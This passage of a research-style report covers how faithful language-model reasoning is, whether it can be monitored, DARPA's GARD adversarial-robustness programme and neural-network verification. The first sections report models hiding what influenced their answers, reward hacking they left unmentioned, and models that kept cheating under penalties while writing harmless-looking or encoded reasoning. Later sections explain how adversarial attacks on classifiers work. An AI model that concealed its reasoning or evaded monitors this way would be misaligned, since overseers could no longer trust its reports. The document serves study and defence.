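They first tested whether the reasoning affected the answer in cases classed as unfaithful by the hint test. When they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of these cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for one model. They then sampled each answer repeatedly. With the professor hint, one model had a probability of nearly 0.9 of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. For hints hidden in data tags or visual marks,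 more attempts barely raised the probability.

Their third method separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. In the metals example, the probabilities might be as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Question | Reasoning supplied | Probability of answering C |
|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | Written without the hint | 5% |
| With the hint | Written without the hint | 25% |
| Without the hint | Written after seeing the hint | 35% |

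The hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points, the difference between the first two rows. Its indirect effect through the reasoning is 30 points, the difference between the first and third rows. In the experiments with the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor.

This is good evidence that the text helps produce the answer. But someone who reads the argument about crucibles still can't tell that the professor's opinion prompted it. If the purpose is to detect improper influence, omitting the influence is as bad as denying it. The repeated sampling is also less convincing than the other two methods, because the language model that judged whether a text mentioned the hint was inaccurate. Zaman and Srivastava themselves found that only 36 per cent of the mentions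 it reported were real, and a single false report in 16 attempts counts as success.

### Shortening or corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also test whether a model uses its stated reasoning by damaging that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. If the model gives the same answer after the first sentence as after the full reasoning, the later sentences probably did not determine it.

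In another test, the researchers inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one question, 30 per cent of a population owned a television and 24 per cent of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2 per cent. When the researchers changed 24 to 20 in the reasoning, the model calculated 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. In this case, the answer depended on the written steps.

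The results varied between tasks. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time and raised accuracy from 28 to 43 per cent. On easy science questions, it changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time, and accuracy was 96 per cent with or without it. The model apparently needed to write out its reasoning for the algebra but not for the science. However, on a set of logic questions, the reasoning often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a model's answers can depend on its reasoning without being more accurate because of it.

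Lanham and colleagues also checked for the other two kinds of unfaithfulness. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots gave the model just as much text to process but did not improve accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to performance, so the exact phrasing did not seem to carry hidden information.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied the effect of difficulty in more detail. They took reasoning that had led to a right answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue. Google's Gemma 2 9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 per cent on general exam questions, and 40.9 per cent on hard reasoning tasks. The type of corruption differed between tasks, so they also compared cases where they had changed only a number. These changes led to wrong answers about 16 times as often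 in difficult multi-step arithmetic as in school mathematics.

Difficulty depends on the model. A problem that one model must work out in writing may be easy enough for a stronger model to solve without written steps, even if it still writes some. Jia and Mu also found that a model trained specifically to reason was much less likely to follow the planted errors. They note that their test shows whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it describes the model's internal computation.

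Even on hard problems, the written steps may be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to school mathematics problems often follow invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found blatantly illogical shortcuts in models' reasoning on problems with no planted hints. When asked in a separate session to check its own reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged all 13 questions on which people had confirmed such a shortcut. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models know when they are being illogical. But the model also flagged 40 of the other 56 questions, so flagging all 13 is much less impressive.

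### Predicting answers to altered questions

An incomplete explanation can still help people anticipate what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. DARPA's researchers used a similar test in which people predicted a system's decisions, but here five other language models made the predictions.

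For example, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. A predictor sees the patient's details and the decision, then guesses what the model will say about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

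If accuracy rises from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 9/30, or 30 per cent. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the models' scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. The results were similar when the predictors saw chains of thought instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models, including stronger ones, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information specific to that model and are not merely sensible arguments for the answer.

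Some explanations were badly wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Depending on the model, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors guessed wrong. The test supports using explanations as evidence about behaviour, but not relying on any single one.

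Researchers can also ask a model to edit a question so that its own answer would change, then run the edited question to see whether the answer does change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But Lanham and colleagues had found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most tasks, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among the leading commercial models. How size affects faithfulness seems to depend on which kind of faithfulness the test measures.

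### How training changes what the text reveals

A chain of thought can be useful for oversight even if it isn't fully faithful. Researchers call it monitorable if a person or another model can use it to detect particular behaviour, such as cheating on a task. Training can make such behaviour easier or harder to detect in this way.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time, according to Young. Penalising bad reasoning can make a model's stated reasoning even less reliable. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for suspicious reasoning kept cheating but wrote harmless-looking reasoning. In other work it cites, penalising particular phrases led models to encode their reasoning. After such training, a harmless-looking chain of thought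 is poor evidence of good behaviour.

Developers also train models to reason more briefly, to save time and money. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that this training mostly reduced faithfulness in three small models, but the models still acknowledged biasing cues about as often as before.

Training can also make stated reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewards reasoning that gives more information about the output than the question alone does. This largely restored monitorability where earlier training had damaged it, and improved it in other models. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains models to write reasoning from which another model can predict their answers to altered questions. In one example, the trained model argues for "yes", then says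 that it is deferring to the user's opinion and answers "no". Before training, its reasoning did not mention the user's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava warn against training models simply to mention artificial hints, because the models may not learn to disclose the influences that matter in real use. Rewarding reasoning that helps predict answers seems better, because it doesn't specify in advance which influences to mention.

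Without such training, more capable models may reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's chains of thought are harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they are shorter and more often nearly empty. Most of the gap disappears when OpenAI compares long chains of similar length. On some health questions, though, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers while the reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". Astra's final answers to those questions mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. Overall, monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers.

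It is hard to tell whether other developers' models are changing in the same way. Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026, and found that none reported a set of tests covering all three kinds of unfaithfulness. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, while Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover faithfulness systematically. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish such results for every major model, and to give qualified outsiders access to the unedited reasoning to check the results.

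## DARPA's GARD programme: image classifiers under deliberate attack

In February 2019, while its Explainable AI programme was still running, DARPA invited proposals for a four-year programme on robustness. The call, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), sought defences against people who make machine learning systems err by manipulating their inputs. DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a well-known example in which a model of the kind used in self-driving cars mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign, although people could still recognise the stop sign.

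### Attackers, not noise

GARD covered attackers who know every parameter of the model, attackers who can only send it inputs and observe the outputs, and attackers who know almost nothing about it. They may edit a digital image, put a sticker on a real object, or poison the training data. Every team that built defences had to work on still images and also on sound, video or both. DARPA wanted defences against whole classes of attack and refused to fund work aimed at a single known attack.

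It also ruled out research on robustness to ordinary noise, because an attacker may reliably produce inputs that are too improbable to matter under most models of noise.

An invented example shows how much more an attack can change a model's output than random noise of the same size. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten categories such as horse, ship and truck, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose that a linear model multiplies each number by either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "horse" if the total is above zero. For one photograph of a horse, the total is 0.5. If noise moves every number up or down by 0.03 at random, the changes mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by less than 0.02. An attacker who knows the weights can instead move every number by 0.03 in the direction that lowers the total. The total then falls by 0.92 to −0.42,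 and the model no longer answers "horse". Random noise is extremely unlikely to have the same effect, so testing the model with noise would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

### The worst change within a small range

Researchers therefore judge a classifier by the most harmful change that an attacker could make within some limit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal of a defence as

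min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here f is the classifier with parameters θ, x is an image and y is its correct label. The loss L is large when the answer is wrong, E is the average over the data, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10, the attacker may usually alter all 3,072 numbers in an image, but none by more than 8/255, which is 8 steps on the 256-shade scale of digital images.

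The formula describes a contest. The attacker picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible, and the developer picks the parameters that make this worst loss as small as possible. Adversarial training carries out the contest step by step:

1. Take some training images and give each a small random change within the limit.
2. Calculate, for every number in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Move each number a little in that direction, for example by 2/255.
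3. If any number is now more than 8/255 from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually ten times in all.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

Steps 1 to 4 on their own are an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). They only approximate the worst change, and they make each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

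When DARPA launched GARD, it regarded adversarial training as promising because the method is designed to withstand any attack within the limit, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. But the method was slow and did not protect against attackers who changed images in other ways.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training also makes models worse at classifying unaltered images. Papers on defences seldom report the size of this loss, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones. Where the comparison was with an undefended model of exactly the same architecture, the average loss in accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, it was 8.5 points, although the limit there was only 4/255. The undefended figures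 come from many sources with different training recipes, so small differences between these averages mean little.

Researchers disagree about how much of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who constructed an artificial problem in which some loss is unavoidable. In this problem, one strong feature points to the right answer for 90 per cent of images, and no small change can affect it. A thousand weak features each lean very slightly towards the right answer, and together they are almost always right. However, an attacker can reverse each slight lean with an equally slight change.

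A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 90 per cent of the time, with or without an attack. To reach 99 per cent on unaltered images, a classifier must get at least nine-tenths of the images right where the strong feature is wrong, so it has to give the weak features more weight than the strong one. An attacker can then reverse the weak features, which limits accuracy under attack to 9 per cent at most. This proves that accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack can conflict, but it does not show that photographs of horses and trucks resemble the artificial problem.

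Zhang and colleagues, whom Bunzel also cites, divided the errors under attack into two kinds. The model misclassifies some images even without an attack, and it classifies others correctly, but they lie so close to the boundary between two answers that a small change pushes them across. Training can move the boundary away from these images, but the model may then misclassify others. Their training method, TRADES, lets developers choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness.

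Part of the loss in accuracy was probably due to the methods and models of the time. In 2019, the average adversarially trained ImageNet model was 25 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best undefended model. By 2024, the gap was under 14 points.

### GARD's two scores

DARPA built its goals for GARD on four measurements of accuracy:

- N: the undefended model, not under attack
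- P: the undefended model under attack
- M: the model with the new defence, under attack
- B: the model with an existing defence, under attack

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares this recovery with that of the existing defence, for which DARPA suggested adversarial training:

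DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 95 to 5 per cent, an existing defence raises it to 30, and a new one raises it to 50. The new defence recovers 45 of the 90 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The existing defence recovers 25 points, so the DIBD is 45/25, or 1.8.

The goals rose in each of the programme's three phases:

| | Phase 1 (DFOM / DIBD) | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
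|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound and video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

Whether a team could reach the DIBD goals depended on how bad the existing defence was. If a defence cannot make a model more accurate under attack than it was without one, M is at most N, and so

DIBD ≤ (N − P) / (B − P)

A DIBD of 3 or more is possible only if the existing defence recovers at most a third of the lost accuracy, so that B − P is no more than a third of N − P. In the example, B could be no higher than 35 per cent. If the existing defence recovers half of the loss, even a perfect new one scores only 2.

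The goal of 100 for sound and video could be met only if the existing defence recovered less than 1 per cent of the loss. This may have been realistic, since defences for sound and video were rare in 2019, but it made the score very sensitive to small changes in the existing defence's result. If that defence recovers half a percentage point instead of one, the DIBD doubles even though the new defence has not changed.

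DARPA also wanted the scores to meet the targets "in the 90th percentile" of results from random samples of inputs. The phrase could mean that nine samples out of ten must meet the target, or that only the best tenth need to. DARPA planned to consider other factors, such as computing time and energy, since a defence could meet the targets and still be impractical.

### What GARD delivered

GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said in the Open Source Initiative interview *How to secure AI systems* that the programme had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defences, while companies did most of the work on testing. Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led one of the teams.

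The programme's most visible products are tools and data for testing defences, which DARPA (2021) released to the public:

- **Armory** is a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in repeatable scenarios. Draper describes it as a tool for people who test AI systems, including systems bought from others.
- **The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)** is a software library of attacks and defences for people who build systems. It existed before GARD, which expanded it, and Armory relies on it.
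- **APRICOT** is a set of images for studying adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that attackers place in a real scene to fool systems that detect objects.
- **The Google Research Self-Study repository** contains deliberately broken defences, so that researchers can practise finding the faults.

In March 2024, Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office responsible for GARD, said that some of the programme's tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD for fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending. IBM has since worked with the same Pentagon office to extend ART for uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. The developers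 of Armory archived the original version in 2024 and replaced it with Armory-library, which the US Army has also funded.

It is much harder to tell whether the defences met their goals. Turek called them "state-of-the-art", but that would be true of the best available defence whatever its score. Neither DefenseScoop nor DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, reports a DFOM or DIBD. Draper did not expect any defence to be perfect forever, despite the word "guaranteeing" in the programme's name. He hoped developers would share a toolbox so that a defence against any new attack could spread quickly.

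### Why published defences kept failing

Without scores from GARD, the best guide to progress is the published research on defences, but many of its results have been wrong. Researchers would report high robust accuracy after their defended model withstood their own attack, but the accuracy would fall sharply when somebody else tried an adaptive attack.

A common cause is that the defence interferes with the attacker's search without removing the harmful changes. PGD follows the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the loss. If a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few shades before classification, most tiny changes have no effect, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the gradient, and the changes found this way often work on the complete system. Defences that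 add randomness can also disrupt PGD because the gradient is different each time, but an attacker can average it over many runs.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes how researchers built adaptive attacks against thirteen published defences. They read each defence's paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, and wrote a new loss function that gradient descent could optimise. If the attack failed, they tried again using what they had learned. They stress that many of the techniques behind these defences may still have merit.

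*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives detailed advice on testing defences, but researchers have not always followed it. AI-Guardian, for example, was accepted at a leading security conference, but *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) reports an attack that reduced its accuracy to zero. The paper describes the defence as "obviously insecure" because its evaluation departed from a published checklist. However, the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range, about eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

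GARD's rules may have made this kind of testing harder. DARPA told the teams to rely on published attacks and ruled inventing new ones out of scope. The testing team could adapt published attacks to each scenario, but a new defence often requires a new attack. If the testers' attacks were too weak, M and both of GARD's scores would be too high.

### A standard attack and a public ranking

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of expert time, and the results are hard to compare. AutoAttack, a standard alternative, combines four attacks, some of which use the model's gradients while others only query it. It has no settings that researchers could choose badly. According to *RobustBench*, a large study that applied AutoAttack to published defences found lower robust accuracy for almost all of them than the original papers had reported.

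*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, presents a public ranking based on AutoAttack. To make a standard attack informative, the ranking generally excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that solve an optimisation problem for each input. These properties often only make attacks harder to carry out. The restrictions could also exclude a defence that works, although the ranking makes an exception for defences with a mathematical guarantee.

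In one demonstration, Croce and colleagues attacked a defended model in two ways on the same 50 images. Its accuracy was 58 per cent under PGD and 52 per cent under only two of AutoAttack's four parts. They also welcome attacks designed for a particular model and rank each model by its lowest known robust accuracy.

That policy seems to have changed the order of the top models. Bunzel uses AutoAttack scores and ranks a model called MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.3 per cent. Croce and colleagues list the same model at 73.1 per cent, just below one from Bartoldson's team. For another MeanSparse model, on ImageNet, the two sources give 62.1 and 58.9 per cent respectively. Somebody probably found a stronger attack on MeanSparse, which would mean that AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness.

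The table shows the progress recorded in the ranking. When Bunzel examined it in July 2026, its newest models dated from 2024.

| | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained in 2019 | 87.0% | 49.3% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 76.5% | 0% |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained in 2019 | 62.6% | 29.2% |
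| ImageNet, most robust model | 78.6% | 59.7% |

These figures give a rough idea of how difficult GARD's goals were. If the undefended model supplies N and P, and the 2019 model supplies B, the best defence on CIFAR-10 has a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.5. On ImageNet, the best defence scores 0.78 and 2.0. The ImageNet defence would narrowly meet the goals for GARD's second phase, but neither defence would meet those for the third. With these baselines, even a perfect defence could not have reached a DIBD of 3, since the maximum is 1.9 on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on ImageNet.

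The comparison favours the new defences, because the best defended models are larger than the undefended ones in the table. GARD also used its own scenarios, and DARPA considered most datasets in earlier research too simple to test large-scale defences.

The DFOM goal of 0.95 may have been out of reach for a different reason. On CIFAR-10, it would require a robust accuracy of about 90 per cent. Bartoldson and colleagues trained models of many sizes on different amounts of artificial data and used the results to predict the effect of further scaling. They estimate that robust accuracy will level off near 90 per cent. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

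They then showed people the altered images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy under AutoAttack is also about 90 per cent. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the image so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model that labelled such an image "deer" might be right about what it now showed, but would be marked wrong because the original label was "horse". The study was small, but it suggests that the usual limit allows some changes that it should not, and that a perfect score would therefore not be desirable.

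### Small changes and real attackers

The benchmarks also leave out much of what real attackers do. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels a great deal but cannot change the rest, and the sticker has to work from many distances and angles. An attacker trying to get malware past an AI scanner can rewrite the file freely as long as it still runs. Draper says attackers fooled a commercial scanner this way as early as 2017 and then attacked the vendor's customers.

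DARPA has made the same criticism. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation on a later DARPA programme, Bastian (2025) says that most academic work leaves out the full system around the model and attacks that are physically possible. In SABER, a team of attackers tries to disrupt complete systems, using physical tricks, hacking and electronic warfare as well as adversarial examples. One measure of success is how much the attackers reduce the average speed of a self-driving ground vehicle. The programme also counts the time and money the attackers spend, which the limit of 8/255 does not measure.

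Croce and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is useful in other ways. They cite work in which robust models were easier to interpret, adapted better to new tasks, or withstood kinds of alteration absent from their training. These benefits do not always appear. In the team's own demonstration, three adversarially trained models did much worse than an undefended one on images with simulated fog, although such training helps on average across many kinds of image damage.

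A better argument for small changes is that they allow an exact test, because everyone can agree on which changes count and almost all of them leave the correct answer as it was. Bartoldson and colleagues worry that if researchers cannot solve this problem even for tiny pictures in ten categories, protecting much larger models may be impractical. This worry is reasonable for attackers who can edit digital images directly, but it applies less clearly to stickers, because a person with a sticker cannot adjust every pixel. A model's benchmark result might not predict whether it can withstand stickers. DARPA's call for GARD therefore required at least one test in the physical world in every phase.

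## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: robustness by proof

Unlike a failed attack, a proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody would think to test. One of the best-known test cases for such proofs is a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft.

ACAS Xu originally looked up its advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that such testing cannot rule out mistakes in situations that fall between the tested ones.

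The prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn is necessary), weak left and weak right turns at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and strong right turns at 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

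### What Reluplex proved and refuted

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have. Each combines a range of inputs with a condition on the outputs. The third, for example, concerns an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching nearly head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. In that situation, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the general form of the problem. For a network Φ, a set X of inputs and a set S of unsafe outputs, a verifier has to show that

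for every x in X: Φ(x) is not in S

Each neuron adds up weighted values from the previous layer and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero. If researchers knew which neurons had negative results, the whole network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm called the simplex method could solve them efficiently. However, 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of negative and non-negative results, or about 10⁹⁰.

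Reluplex extends the simplex method to avoid checking most combinations of neuron states. It searches for an input that violates the property. It starts from provisional values that may break the ReLU rule at some neurons, and repairs those neurons one at a time. Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one for each state of a neuron, only after that neuron has needed five repairs. After it had split on about a tenth of the neurons, the possible ranges of values often determined the states of the rest. The property is false if Reluplex finds a violation and holds if it eliminates every case.

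The table shows six of the ten properties. The times are totals for all the networks that Reluplex decided.

| Situation | Required output | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | True of 41 networks, 4 undecided | 110 hours |
| The same | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | True of 1 network, false of 35 | 23 hours |
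| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | True of all 42 networks | 8 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left | "Strong right" | True (1 network) | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Undecided (1 network) | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False (1 network) | 11 hours |

Across all ten properties, Reluplex proved 130 cases, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. The 166 cases it settled took about ten days of computing in total.

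Only one of the two refuted properties revealed a real fault. In the failure after "weak left", the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

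Katz and colleagues also tested robustness in the narrower sense of whether small input changes could alter the network's advice. At one of five arbitrary input points, they proved that changing each input by up to 0.025 could not alter the advice, but found a change of at most 0.05 that did.

### Passing bounds through a network

Many newer verifiers work mainly by calculating bounds. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(2x − y + 0.5), where x is between 0.4 and 0.6 and y is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result is smallest when x is smallest and y is largest:

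2 × 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0

It is largest when x is largest and y is smallest:

2 × 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.6

Both numbers are positive, so ReLU does not change them and the output lies in [1.0, 1.6]. The verifier passes this range to the next layer and continues to the end of the network. If every value in the final range satisfies the property, the verifier has proved it.

The bounds loosen because the ranges don't record how neurons depend on the same inputs. Suppose a second neuron computes ReLU(2x + y), which lies in [0.9, 1.5], and the network's output is the first neuron minus the second. Subtracting the ranges gives [−0.5, 0.7]. But the 2x terms cancel, so the output is actually 0.5 − 2y, which lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. The calculated range is three times as wide as the true one because it allows x to be 0.4 in one neuron and 0.6 in the other. Each further layer combines ranges that are already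 too wide, so the final bounds of a deep network may be too loose to prove anything.

Branch-and-bound tightens the bounds by splitting the input range into smaller cases. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 0.6. The range [−0.5, 0.7] doesn't prove this. If the verifier treats x from 0.4 to 0.5 and x from 0.5 to 0.6 as separate cases, it gets [−0.3, 0.5] for each, which proves the property. If either case were still undecided, the verifier would split it again.

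Better verifiers bound each neuron with linear functions of the inputs instead of fixed numbers, so the 2x would cancel out. They still lose precision at any neuron whose value before ReLU could be negative or positive, because a straight line cannot match the bend at zero. Splitting the problem at that neuron removes the error, but every split can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance. Designers of verifiers for large networks therefore usually accept that some true properties will go unproved.

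### The 2026 competition

Progress since Reluplex has been fast. Researchers compare their tools every year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run all of them on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams and 30 benchmarks.

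In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found violations in the other 47. PyRAT, one of the three, needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 cases. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, since most of the tools use graphics processors.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108 and gave no incorrect answers.

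| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its cases allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but every pixel may change by up to 1/255, their architecture is harder to bound, and the α,β-CROWN team removed the easy cases when it designed the benchmark.

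Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases. This may be a breakthrough or the result of a bug. The scoring cannot distinguish the two, because the organisers only detect a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had left out images for which they could find a counterexample. ACT gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which had one such result.

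A proof by computer is only as reliable as the program that produced it. Rounding is one source of error, because most verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues limited the rounding errors in Reluplex but could not guarantee that its answers were correct. Ladner and colleagues hope that verifiers will eventually have to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

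### Guarantees for larger models

Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt on GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. For 20 of 50 texts, the method certified that the predicted next token would stay the same if the numbers representing the input changed by up to 0.002. This is not a strict proof, because the method relies on a safety factor the researchers chose by checking which value eliminated the errors they observed.

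Developers can also build a guarantee into the network by limiting how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. If the top score leads by 0.6, and a change of size r to the input can reduce the lead by at most 2r, then no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the answer. This takes hardly any extra computation, and *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with a billion parameters. But the limit can make a network less accurate. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories, an earlier network of this kind classified only 41.2 per cent of images correctly, and only 29.0 per cent both correctly and with a guarantee at the smallest radius tested. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that such limits are a poor fit for language models, partly because they prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks need.

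Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier because it only requires running the model. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the classifier on each, and takes the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed model. A small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies given each answer can change only by a limited amount.

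If the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has probability at least pA, and every other answer has probability at most pB, then the smoothed model's answer cannot change within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ⁻¹, which is unrelated to the network Φ above, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is −1.28, so R is about 0.64.

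The radius limits the total length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in the image. An attacker could apply all 0.64 to one number or spread it out. In a CIFAR-10 image, an even spread changes each number by just under 3/255, well below the 8/255 usual in attack benchmarks. More noise can give a larger radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify.

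Developers cannot calculate pA and pB exactly for a large network, so they estimate them from noisy copies of the input. The guarantee therefore holds with a probability that the developer chooses, such as 99.9 per cent, and a higher probability requires more copies or a smaller radius. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. An attacker may still be able to fool the original classifier with a much smaller change, so a developer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed model, which runs the network many times for each answer.

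### What aviation authorities ask for

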